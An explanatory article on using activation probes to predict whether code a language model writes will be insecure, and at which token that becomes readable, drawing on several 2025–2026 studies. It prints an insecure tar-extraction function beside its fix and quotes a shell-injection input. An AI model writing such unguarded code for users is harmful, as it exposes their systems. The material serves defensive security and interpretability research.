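# When insecure code becomes readable in a language model's activations: before or after the model writes it

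## What does it mean to read a vulnerability in a model's activations?

For each fragment of text, a large language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose the next fragment. Researchers can record these activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them. A line of research, mostly from 2026, uses probes to predict whether a piece of code has a security vulnerability.

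The usefulness of such a probe depends on when the signal appears. A tool might be able to stop or redirect the model if the signal appears before the model has written the flawed line. If it appears only afterwards, the probe is a kind of code scanner, a tool that already exists.

Vulnerabilities are common in code written by language models. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on 119 programming tasks, with a hundred attempts per task. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that produced working code but failed a security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

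### How a model writes code

A model handles text in tokens: a short word, part of a longer one, a bracket. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program is a product of such steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes out roughly like this:

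P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token is normally drawn at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that at higher temperatures, one prompt yields many programs that share a purpose but may differ in security. So before the model has written anything, it is often not yet settled whether the program will be insecure, and there is only a probability, which later tokens raise or lower.

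Inside the network, each token position has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Later papers credit Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with the now standard way of describing this. Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention + feed-forward

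The attention part brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward part works on one position alone. "Activation" or "hidden state" here means the vector h at one position and one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that several of the security studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*). A function of 200 tokens therefore produces 6,400 vectors, and a researcher has to choose which to probe.

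Each position in the text can attend to earlier positions but not later ones, so its activation vector doesn't depend on what the model writes next. Researchers can therefore let the model write a program, test it, and then run the finished text through the model in a single pass to recover the activations from the time of writing, up to rounding error. Feeding the model fixed text instead of sampling new tokens is called teacher forcing.

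### A function that unpacks an archive

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that unpacks a tar archive, a single file that bundles many others, into a given folder. A model might answer with this:

```python
import os
import tarfile

def unpack(archive, dest):
    root = os.path.realpath(dest)
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        tar.extractall(root)
```

Or with this:

```python
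import os
import tarfile

def unpack(archive, dest):
    root = os.path.realpath(dest)
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        for member in tar.getmembers():
            target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, member.name))
            if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
                raise ValueError("member outside destination")
            if not (member.isfile() or member.isdir()):
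                raise ValueError("links and devices refused")
        tar.extractall(root)
```

Both functions work on an ordinary archive. But an attacker can build an archive in which one file is named `../../home/ann/.bashrc`. The sequence `../` means "parent folder", so the short function writes outside the destination folder and overwrites a file elsewhere. The long function checks where each file would be written and rejects any that would fall outside the destination. It also rejects links, because a symbolic link in an archive can affect the files that come after it, according to the *tarfile* page of the Python documentation.

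The short function is insecure on Python 3.13 and older because `extractall` trusts the archive completely unless the programmer passes a filter. Python 3.14 made a stricter filter, `data`, the default, and this filter rejects paths outside the destination. However, an advisory from the Python Software Foundation, PSF (2025), describes a flaw that let links in an archive point outside the folder despite the filter. The same code can therefore be safe on one machine and dangerous on another, and the activations can't show which unless the prompt names the version.

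MITRE's *CWE-22* entry calls this mistake path traversal. CWE, or Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public catalogue that numbers types of software and hardware weakness. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, so a CWE number identifies a type of mistake rather than a particular exploitable bug. The types are worth separating here because a missing check takes several lines to fix, whereas a weak encryption algorithm can be one wrong word in an otherwise identical call, and there is no reason to expect both to become readable at the same moment.

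### Where the labels come from

Training a probe requires programs labelled as secure or insecure. A static analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL can supply the labels by searching source code for insecure patterns without running it. This is quick but misses many vulnerabilities. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows a CodeQL rule for web-address checks that catches two insecure implementations, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older comparison on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

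The alternative is to run the code. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has a functional test and a security test for each of its 119 tasks. For the tar function, a security test could unpack an archive with a `../` path in it and check whether a file was written outside the destination folder. The functional test is just as important, because a function that does nothing would pass the security test.

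Tests also miss vulnerabilities. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) uses CWEval and prints a model's tar function that counts as secure. The function compares folders with `os.path.commonprefix`, which works character by character, so with `/srv/out` as the destination it would accept a file bound for `/srv/out-old`. In these studies, "secure" means that the test's attacks failed or that the analyser found nothing.

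What a probe learns depends on how the code is labeled. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) label code with CodeQL and acknowledge that its false negatives are unquantified. Strictly speaking, a probe trained on these labels learns to predict whether CodeQL flags the code. Sternfeld and colleagues' main target is "functional and secure" code. All other code falls into the opposite class, including code that does not work, so a probe for that target partly predicts whether code is broken.

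### Training and scoring a probe

Take the vector h from one layer and one kind of position in many labelled programs. The usual probe is a logistic regression, as in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024). It has one weight for each number in h, plus a constant b, and outputs

P(insecure | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h means: multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. Training adjusts w and b until the output is high for the insecure programs and low for the secure ones. Geometrically w is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it a vector lies. Wendlinger and colleagues get a direction more cheaply, by subtracting the average activation for insecure code from the average for secure code, and found that it barely moved after 50 pairs.

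Probes are deliberately simple because a large enough classifier could work out from scratch whether the code is secure, and its success would be weak evidence about what the language model had already computed. Even a simple probe's success shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it.

A probe has to be scored on programs that were not used in training. Yan and Yao, for instance, train on 80% of their data and validate on the other 20%. Accuracy can mislead when most programs are secure. If nine in ten are secure, a probe that always outputs "secure" is right 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report the AUC (also AUROC), which is the chance that the probe gives a random insecure program a higher score than a random secure one. For example, if three insecure programs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two secure ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the insecure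 program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it doesn't show what score should trigger an alarm or how many false alarms would follow.

### Which position, exactly?

| Position | In the tar example | Text available to the model there |
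|---|---|---|
| Inside the prompt | the word "tar" in the request | part of the request |
| Prompt-final | the last token before the code | the whole request, no code |
| In the code, before the vulnerable span | `with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:` | the request and some harmless code |
| At the vulnerable span | `tar.extractall(root)` | some or all of the dangerous call |
| After the span | the end of the function, or later code | the finished mistake |

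Researchers often read activations at the last position of the prompt because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, only that position has access to the entire input. In a chat model, the token there is often a formatting marker rather than a word of the request.

The "vulnerable span" depends on the type of flaw. For a weak algorithm, the span is the tokens that name it. The short tar function has no wrong token. It ends with `tar.extractall(root)`, as the safe version does, but no check comes before that line. When a check is missing, the span is the dangerous call that the check should have guarded.

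Some studies do not pick a single token position. Yan and Yao average the activations over every token of the response before they train their probes. This is a reasonable way to compare layers, but the average mixes states from before and after the flaw, so it can't show whether the flaw was readable before the model wrote it.

Then there is an off-by-one problem, which sounds like a technicality and can change what a result means. The vector at position t does not produce token t, which is already in the text. It produces the probabilities for the token after it. In the formula of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

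p(next token | text up to t) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final-layer vector at position t. LN rescales it, W turns the result into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

When the last line of the short function has reached `tar.extractall(root`, the model can still block the `../` trick by writing `, filter="data")`, or it can close the bracket and leave the code vulnerable. The vector at `root` sets the probabilities of these continuations, so a probe that predicts insecurity from that vector is anticipating a flaw that hasn't been written yet. If the software then samples `)` and feeds it in, the model computes a new vector at that position, which reflects the closed bracket. A probe on this vector recognises a flaw already in the text.

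People might say that a model both predicts and recognises a vulnerability "at the vulnerable token". Stored activations are usually indexed by the input token, so the activation "at" the closing bracket is the one computed after the model has read the bracket. A claim of early warning needs the activation from the position before. If the odds at `root` were 60 to 40, even a perfect reading of that activation could not show which token would come next, because it had not yet been sampled. The distinction is less clear when a vulnerability spans several tokens. At `tar.extractall(`, part of the unguarded call is already there to recognise, but the model has not yet omitted the filter.

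Studying prediction requires code that the model wrote itself, because only then are the activations before the flaw part of the process that produced it. Someone else wrote the code in a fixed dataset, so a probe can only test for recognition, meaning whether the activations register a flaw that is already in the text.

### What a good score has to beat

The model computes its activations from the text, so for a given model they cannot contain anything that the text does not already determine. A probe can show that the model has put some of that information into a form that is easy to read out. Testing whether this adds anything requires a text-only baseline, which is a predictor given only the visible text up to the same position. It could be a logistic regression on word counts or a separate language model. If most tar functions in the data are insecure, the word "tar" in the prompt is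 already a decent predictor, and a probe may have found little more than that word. When the probe and the baseline both reach an AUC of 0.75, the activations have added nothing measurable. A baseline given only the prompt is too weak a comparison for a probe halfway through the code, because it lacks the code written so far.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) instead compares the probe with the model's own answer when asked whether a file is vulnerable. On pairs of vulnerable and repaired files, the model usually gave both files the same verdict. A probe that does better detects information that the model's answer leaves out, but a simple analysis of the text might detect just as much.

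The other worry is leakage, which occurs when the test data overlap so closely with the training data that a probe can score well by memorizing training examples. A model that writes the tar function ten times will write several near-copies. Yan and Yao sample ten responses per prompt and remove duplicates, but near-copies can remain. It is safer to put all responses to a given prompt in either the training set or the test set.

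Sternfeld and colleagues make 18 small edits to each token of a prompt, mostly typos, and hold out 20% of the results for testing. The training and test sets therefore both contain versions of the same request, often with edits to the same word. Their mean AUC of about 0.70 measures how well a probe can sort typos in a familiar task, which is easier than judging a new one. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* sets a harder test by keeping whole weakness types out of training. If a probe trained only on other CWEs still works on path traversal, its score cannot come from tar functions in its training data.

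## At which token does a program become insecure?

A vulnerability can come from code the model wrote or from code it left out. A missing line has no token of its own to mark when the program became insecure.

### Flaws of commission and flaws of omission

In a flaw of commission, particular tokens make the code insecure. A function that fingerprints software updates with `hashlib.md5(` becomes insecure at `md5`, because attackers can make different files with the same MD5 hash. Using `sha256` there would have been fine. Wendlinger and colleagues note that vulnerabilities are often this local. One of their examples is the C function `gets`, which reads input of any length into a fixed-size buffer, while the safer `fgets` limits how much it reads.

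In a flaw of omission, the model leaves out a check that the code needs, and the missing check has no fixed place. In the short tar function, it could have gone into a helper function at the top of the file, into a loop before `tar.extractall(root)`, or into the call itself as a filter. Treating the dangerous call as the vulnerable span is therefore a convention.

*SPLASH* describes omission as the typical pattern in code that works but fails a security test, and it has a way of giving the gap a location. A second model, the auditor, receives the finished program with an instruction to review it and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The method computes the probability that the auditor would copy each token, once under a security review and once under a review for readability and style, and takes the difference:

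pressure(token) = log P(token | style review) − log P(token | security review)

Where a check is missing, the security reviewer assigns a high probability to the start of one and a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The pressure therefore appears on the first statement after the missing check. On 808 pairs of reference solutions that differ by a known edit, the statement with the most pressure was the edited line 77% of the time, compared with 27% for a random choice. The method uses the whole program, so it finds the flaw after the code is written and doesn't show when the writing model became likely to produce it.

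The two categories, omission and commission, overlap. Sternfeld and colleagues use a similar division, sorting weaknesses by hand according to whether the usual fix is a check or transformation between untrusted input and a sensitive operation, or a safer value for one setting. They point out two cases that fit poorly. Safe AES encryption counts as a setting although it takes several statements, and the usual fix for XPath injection (untrusted text in a query on an XML document) only changes the query string in place. Whether a choice is secure also depends on its purpose. `sha256` is a good choice for fingerprinting a file but a poor one for storing a password, especially without a salt, the random value that makes equal passwords hash differently.

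Later code can also repair an early flaw. A program might switch off certificate checks for a connection, then switch them back on before connecting. After finishing the short `unpack` function, a model might write a second, safe `unpack` further down, which in Python replaces the first. Calling an unfinished program insecure is therefore a prediction about the rest of its code.

### The risk curve

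Write p_t for the probability that the finished program will be insecure, given the prompt and the first t tokens:

p_t = P(insecure | prompt, token 1, …, token t)

The sequence p₀, p₁, p₂, … is the risk curve. It starts at p₀, the risk before any code exists, and ends at 0 or 1, when a security test can determine whether the program is insecure. The randomness comes from the tokens the model has yet to sample, so the curve depends on the model and its temperature, even for the same half-written function. If the model writes out its reasoning before the code, the curve covers that text too.

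Here is a possible curve for the short tar function, with invented numbers:

| Text so far | Risk |
|---|---|
| the prompt | 0.35 |
| … `with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:` | 0.35 |
| … `tar` on the next line | 0.60 |
| … `tar.extractall(root` | 0.60 |
| … `)` | 0.99 |

The risk first jumps at `tar`. The last line of the safe version also begins with this word, but here the model has written it without starting a loop over the archive's members. The risk jumps again when the model closes the bracket without adding a filter. It ends at 0.99 rather than 1 because the model could still write a second `unpack`.

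These numbers are not free to take any values, because the present risk has to equal the average of the possible next risks, weighted by the probability of each next token w:

p_t = Σ P(w | text so far) × p_{t+1}(w)

At `root`, suppose the model closes the bracket with probability 0.6 (risk 0.99) and adds a filter with probability 0.4 (risk 0.01). Then p = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60. One line earlier, suppose the model is equally likely to write `tar` (risk 0.60) or `for` (risk 0.10), which gives p = 0.35. Each value of p is the probability-weighted average of the values that could follow it, so the sequence is a martingale. The risk therefore cannot be certain to rise at the next token, because the current average would already include that rise.

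The curve therefore stays level when averaged over everything the model writes, but it rises when averaged over only the programs that turn out insecure, because those programs were selected by their endings. Any decent forecast would climb towards the flaw in insecure programs, so a plot of probe scores that do this doesn't by itself show that something is building up inside the model.

The same equation limits how much a predictable token can change the risk. Suppose the risk is 0.30 and the next token has a probability of 99%. Whatever the other 1% leads to, the risk after the likely token must lie between 0.293 and 0.303. *SPLASH* proves more generally that the information a stretch of tokens adds about the program's security cannot exceed the total entropy (the model's uncertainty about what to write) over that stretch. The paper uses this to explain why a model's confidence is a poor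 guide to security. The result also offers some hope for early warning, because if a model writes a vulnerable line with near certainty, and nothing later is likely to repair it, the risk must already have been high before the line.

Models often seem to make the choice that leads to insecure code before they write the vulnerable statement. When *SPLASH* ranks statements by how unsure the writing model was, the vulnerable statement comes first in only 5% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. In one program by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the vulnerable line is line 12, which runs a user's expression with `eval`, but the model's uncertainty peaked on line 5, a list of forbidden inputs. The choice that made the program insecure may have come around line 5, although only resampling could confirm it.

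### Settled, drifting or jumping

The probability that the finished program will be insecure can change in different ways as the model writes. For one prompt, it starts at 0.98 and stays there because almost every program the model could write is insecure, and a probe on the last prompt token could in principle detect this. For another, it starts at 0.5 and rises and falls slightly from line to line until it ends at 1. A forecast for this program can improve gradually, but no single token determines the outcome. For a third, the probability stays at 0.5 for eighty tokens and jumps to 1 when the model picks a hash function. No forecast from activations before that choice can do better than chance, because the sampling software has not yet drawn the deciding token.

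The squared steps of the curve add up, on average, to p₀ × (1 − p₀), where p₀ is the starting risk. If p₀ is 0.5, this average is 0.25, which is enough for one jump of 0.5 or 25 steps of 0.1. If p₀ is 0.05, the average is less than 0.05, so large jumps must be rare.

The commitment point is the token after which the curve stays close to 0 or 1, for instance below 0.05 or above 0.95. It can only be identified in hindsight, because a curve at 0.96 might still fall. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses the term differently, for the point in a reasoning text where signals of uncertainty best predict failure. It also describes one class of failures that has no such point, because prediction keeps improving until the end of the text.

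### Measuring the curve by resampling

To estimate p_t, a researcher cuts the program off after token t, lets the model finish it many times, and runs the security test on every result. The share of insecure programs is the estimate. With n continuations its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 50 continuations at p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50), or about 0.07. The difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 0.10, so an apparent jump of 0.1 may well be noise. The method also takes a lot of compute. Sampling 50 continuations at each position in a 200-token function, averaging 100 tokens each, requires generating a million tokens and running the security test 10,000 times.

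The most complete measurements of this kind use questions with short answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token of a response, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from each alternative next token with a probability of at least 5%, and used a second model to extract the final answers. They weighted these answers by the probability of each alternative to get a distribution over answers at every position. This required about a million tokens per response.

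A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on the exam questions of MMLU, 27% on the school maths problems of GSM8k, 7% on story writing and none on tracking coin flips. Most responses without a sudden change had one confident answer from start to finish, as expected if the prompt had already settled the outcome. One sudden change occurred in a response to a question about an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong name, Mia Sara, and the probability shifted sharply to that name.

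Other turning points looked trivial. In one maths problem, the model's most likely answer depended on whether it wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". If code behaves similarly, the token that determines whether a program is secure could look unimportant to reviewers.

With 30 samples per branch, some of the smaller movements could be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this on 100 exam questions with 200 samples per branch, and on two questions with 1,000. They sampled branches at every token for Llama-3-8B and at every sentence for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Most of the fluctuation shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per branch, as sampling noise should. The underlying distributions were flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp forks.

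Neighbouring positions mostly repeat the same information, which makes a security curve easier to trace. Pooling positions between forks took about a quarter of the computation and located the forks just as accurately. Skipping positions was riskier, because the method effectively missed the forks when measurements were 16 or more tokens apart, and a single line of code can be shorter than that. The experiments covered two 8-billion-parameter models and multiple-choice answers, so it is unclear whether long programs have equally few forks.

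The closest method for code comes from the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model. After each token, the method estimates the probability that the finished answer will be correct, and for programming tasks a test suite can be used to check correctness. If a security test replaced the test suite, one minus this probability would be the risk curve. To save samples, the method compares the probabilities at the two ends of a stretch of text, splits the stretch in half if they differ enough, and repeats until it reaches single tokens. It can miss a rise and fall in probability that cancel out within a stretch.

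The main illustration in *Phi-4 Technical Report* is a maths problem that GPT-4o solved with a starting success rate of 31%. The researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token, so the standard error is at most about 0.02. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success likely, and an unlucky "(a" soon afterwards put it at risk again. Many tokens with even lower probabilities barely changed the success rate. The paper also observes that pivotal tokens like these often commit the model to an approach it then handles badly, without being mistakes themselves. The method skips questions with a success rate below 0.2 or above 0.8 because pivotal tokens are rare there, as expected from the limit on total movement.

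*Focused-DPO* (2025) found something similar in programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At certain "error-prone points", the choice of continuation strongly affected whether the code was correct, while the text before and after them had little relation to the result. Both works measure correctness. A missing guard may not follow the same pattern, because the model has several chances to add it.

Interrupting the model and forcing an answer takes less computation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed gpt-oss-20b in a text maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At 98,310 points in its reasoning, they made it choose a direction immediately. The probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They define commitment as the point after which the preferred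 move no longer changes. The preferred move switched six times on average before commitment, which came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

However, a forced choice records what the model would do if it had to stop now, while p_t depends on what it would do if it finished, so a forced choice is not a risk estimate. A model could choose "left" at every interruption and still go right in a third of its continuations. The equivalent for code would be asking the model halfway through whether the program will be secure, which tests how well it answers questions as well as what code it will go on to write.

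### Can activations reveal the curve?

Resampling uses only the text that a model produces. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations could replace it. On ten maths questions, they resampled Llama-3.2-3B's answers token by token and trained a linear probe to predict the whole distribution of answers from the activation at the same position. They measured the error as KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The probe's error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always putting all the probability on the most common answer.

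A probe trained on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read Llama's text had an error of 0.19. So most of the information the Llama probe used was available to any competent reader of the text. The remaining gap of 0.08 may reflect something specific to Llama or Gemma's smaller size.

The test positions came from the same texts as the training positions, which makes the low errors less impressive. If the distribution is flat between forks, a probe can do well at token 61 because it learned the answer at tokens 60 and 62. A harder test would hold out whole questions.

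Zur and colleagues also tried steering the model towards a chosen answer by adding a vector to its activations. In their main example, this worked fairly well until token 114, where Llama wrote the word "loss" and the outcome distribution shifted sharply. After that it almost never worked. Across the tokens of that example, steering success and the probability that the model would reach the chosen answer without steering had a correlation of 0.57, with both on a log scale.

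### The best possible score at the prompt

Even a forecaster that knows p₀ exactly for every prompt can't predict which tokens the sampler will draw. Its AUC therefore has a ceiling, which depends on how much p₀ varies across prompts.

If every prompt has a risk of 0.5, the forecaster gives every program the same score. Every comparison between an insecure and a secure program is then a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 0.5. No probe on the prompt can do better except by luck, whatever the model's internal states contain.

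Now suppose half the prompts have a risk of 0.2 and half a risk of 0.8, and the model writes 1,000 programs for each half. The low-risk half yields 200 insecure programs and the high-risk half yields 800, so a random insecure program comes from a high-risk prompt with probability 0.8. A random secure program comes from a low-risk prompt with the same probability.

| Insecure program's prompt | Secure program's prompt | Probability | Credit |
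|---|---|---|---|
| high risk | low risk | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 |
| high risk | high risk | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ½ |
| low risk | low risk | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ½ |
| low risk | high risk | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

The best possible AUC is 0.64 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.80. It would be 0.90 with risks of 0.1 and 0.9, and 5/6 (about 0.83) with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1.

An AUC of 0.78 is therefore close to the maximum a probe could reach on the 0.2 and 0.8 prompts, but well below the maximum on prompts whose outcomes are already settled. The AUC alone doesn't show which case applies, but sampling ten or twenty programs per prompt gives a rough estimate of the maximum.

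On real coding tasks, the prompt seems to largely determine whether a program will be insecure. For 86% of the insecure working programs in *SPLASH*, all the other samples from the same model, task and temperature were also insecure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each program had at most two such samples, and at a risk of 0.8, both would be insecure 64% of the time. The 86% figure suggests that the prompts behind these programs typically carried a risk of around 0.9. The task also explained 57% of the variance in insecurity across all the models, compared with 36% in the 0.2 and 0.8 example. The ceiling for a prompt-stage probe on these tasks is probably well above 0.80.

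### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), the model samples nothing at random, so the prompt fixes the program. The curve is therefore at 0 or 1 from the start, and the ceiling is an AUC of 1.0. Sternfeld and colleagues tested how closely this holds in practice by generating three programs for each of 324 combinations of model and task. They found different test results among the three programs in only two cases, which they attribute to rounding on the GPUs.

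A program's security can be hard to predict even when the prompt determines it. In one of the researchers' examples, DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote a tar function with a path check, but left the check out when they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the request. Both outcomes were certain given their prompts, but to predict them, a probe would have to connect a stray letter with a check many lines later.

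Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the code the model writes, so a probe that performs poorly shows that the information is hard to read. The information may not all be in the single vector that the probe receives, because later tokens can attend to every position in the prompt. Sternfeld and colleagues explain their weaker results on insecure settings by suggesting that the model leaves such choices to next-token sampling, but their main experiments used no random sampling. The model may well compute the choice only when it reaches the line with the setting, even though the prompt already determines the result.

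### Pairs from the same prompt

When a study mixes many prompts, a probe can score well by recognising tasks that often lead to insecure code. In *SPLASH*, a task's weakness type alone predicted insecurity with an AUC of 0.77. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) illustrates the problem with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, but only one answer to the second is. A score of 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second has an AUC of 0.9 across all twenty answers, but 0.5 within each question.

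*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) puts this into a formula:

AUC(pooled) = λ × AUC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUC(between)

Here λ is the share of positive–negative comparisons in which both answers come from the same model and question. It is usually tiny. With 100 prompts and ten programs for each, at most 1% of the comparisons between an insecure and a secure program involve the same prompt. If a probe went from chance to perfect within prompts, the pooled AUC would rise by at most 0.005. The pooled AUC is therefore almost useless for measuring whether a probe can tell a model's good attempt at a task from its bad one.

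The remedy is to compare a secure and an insecure program that the same model wrote for the same prompt, as Yan and Yao do in their CODESEC-PAIRS dataset. Everything the prompt determines is then the same for both programs, including the task, the wording and the starting risk, so a predictor that uses only the prompt scores exactly 0.5. A probe at the last prompt token also scores 0.5, because the two programs share every activation up to the first token where they differ. Any separation must come from the tokens sampled from that token on, so a text-only baseline is still needed to show that the activations add information beyond the tokens themselves.

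Same-prompt pairs exist only for prompts that produce both outcomes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of factual errors, samples 20 answers per prompt and keeps the prompts with at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. A prompt with a 5% risk of hallucination would still pass about a quarter of the time, so the kept prompts need not be evenly split between correct and hallucinated answers. In *SPLASH*, eleven open models attempted 899 tasks six times each, and only 1,305 of the 9,889 model-task combinations, about 13%, produced both a secure and an insecure working program. Results from same-prompt pairs therefore describe only a minority of cases and exclude tasks where a model is almost always insecure.

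Two programs from one prompt can also differ in ways unrelated to security. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, and uses a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In 185 of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier. The probe picked out the correct answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, so it had mostly detected which answer was closer to its end. Probes for insecure code face a similar problem because secure programs tend to be longer. At token 60, a function without path checks may be almost finished while the secure version is still partway through them, so a probe could separate the two by their progress alone.

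## How well can insecurity be predicted from the prompt alone?

Two programs written for the same prompt share every activation up to the prompt's end, so a probe there can't distinguish them. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore kept the task fixed but made around two thousand copies of the prompt, each with a different typo, and had a model answer them all. A probe on the last prompt token could predict, to a degree, which copies would lead to secure code (mean AUC of about 0.70). This is the most direct test so far of whether insecurity is readable before the model writes any code.

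### Two thousand typos per request

The requests come from CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. Each one gives the model a function signature, some imports and a comment describing what the function should do, without mentioning security. Every task has a secure and an insecure reference solution, so both outcomes are possible. The typo study used the 108 core tasks (25 in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go) and three open code models: CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B.

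The researchers edited every token of every prompt in 18 ways. Six edits change one letter, six change three letters, and six replace the whole token with one that has a similar embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. Prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so one task yields roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions. The models answered at temperature 0, so any change in the program comes from the edit rather than chance.

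Some tiny edits made the generated code insecure. The stray V in "otherwiseV", at token 26 of 102, led DeepSeek-Coder to drop the path check from its tar function. The new function checks that the archive and the folder exist, then unpacks whatever is inside. In a C++ task about listing a directory, changing "path" to "LotY" led Qwen3-Coder to paste the directory's name into a shell command, so a directory name of `tmp && echo hacked!` runs a second command. Edits could also make code safer. Garbling the words "user ID" in a request for a function that builds a web address led Qwen3-Coder to add a check on the ID that it had previously left out.

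For each model and task where at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome, the researchers trained a separate probe on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the program would be both functional and secure. They held out 20% of the prompts for testing. Logistic regression worked best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a small two-layer neural network worked best for Qwen3-Coder. The choice of layer made little difference. Scores rose slightly through the first third of the network and then levelled off.

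### Missing checks against bad settings

The scores varied a lot between tasks. The mean AUC was 0.753 for "input handling" tasks, where the usual fix adds a check, and 0.674 for "secure defaults" tasks, where the usual fix is a safer setting.

| Task | Family | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| resource exhaustion | input handling | 0.857 |
| command injection | input handling | 0.830 |
| SQL injection | input handling | 0.780 |
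| request forgery (API address) | input handling | 0.763 |
| broken encryption (AES) | secure defaults | 0.761 |
| path traversal (tar) | input handling | 0.749 |
| request forgery (subdomain) | input handling | 0.741 |
| file permissions | secure defaults | 0.728 |
| input validation | input handling | 0.710 |
| eval injection | input handling | 0.706 |
| predictable salt | secure defaults | 0.698 |
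| temporary file | secure defaults | 0.690 |
| weak RSA keys | secure defaults | 0.684 |
| predictable starting value for encryption | secure defaults | 0.673 |
| slow regular expression | secure defaults | 0.658 |
| XPath injection | input handling | 0.640 |
| signature verification | secure defaults | 0.588 |
| weak DSA keys | secure defaults | 0.584 |

Each figure in the table is an average over the models and languages in which the task passed the 10% threshold. When every input-handling task is paired with every secure-defaults task, the input-handling task has the higher AUC in 68 of the 81 pairs. A Mann–Whitney test based on this count gives p = 0.009, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two families did not really differ.

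Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the structure of a function before it starts writing, including whether the function will contain a check, and leaves local choices such as an algorithm or a key size until later. They argue that the two poorly fitting cases support this. AES encryption, whose fix takes several statements, has the highest score in its family, and XPath injection, whose fix is small and local, has the lowest in its own.

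SQL injection has the third-highest AUC of all 18 tasks, even though its usual fix is just as local. The programmer puts a placeholder in the query and passes the value as a separate argument to the same call. This counts against the explanation, which implies that SQL injection should be hard to predict.

At temperature 0, "deferred" can only mean that the model computes the choice later, which the researchers propose to check with probes during generation. But the choice could also be hard to predict because two key sizes are nearly tied. If a model gives them almost equal probability, a tiny numerical change decides which one it writes. A probe would then have difficulty predicting the choice even if the model had already done most of the relevant computation by the end of the prompt.

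### Insecure code or broken code?

Code that doesn't work also misses the "functional and secure" target. Even on the original prompts, which had no typos, only 15% of CodeLlama's C programs and 37% of DeepSeek-Coder's Go programs passed the functional tests. If a typo confuses the model, it may write a program that crashes, and a probe that detects the confusion would be scored as predicting insecurity.

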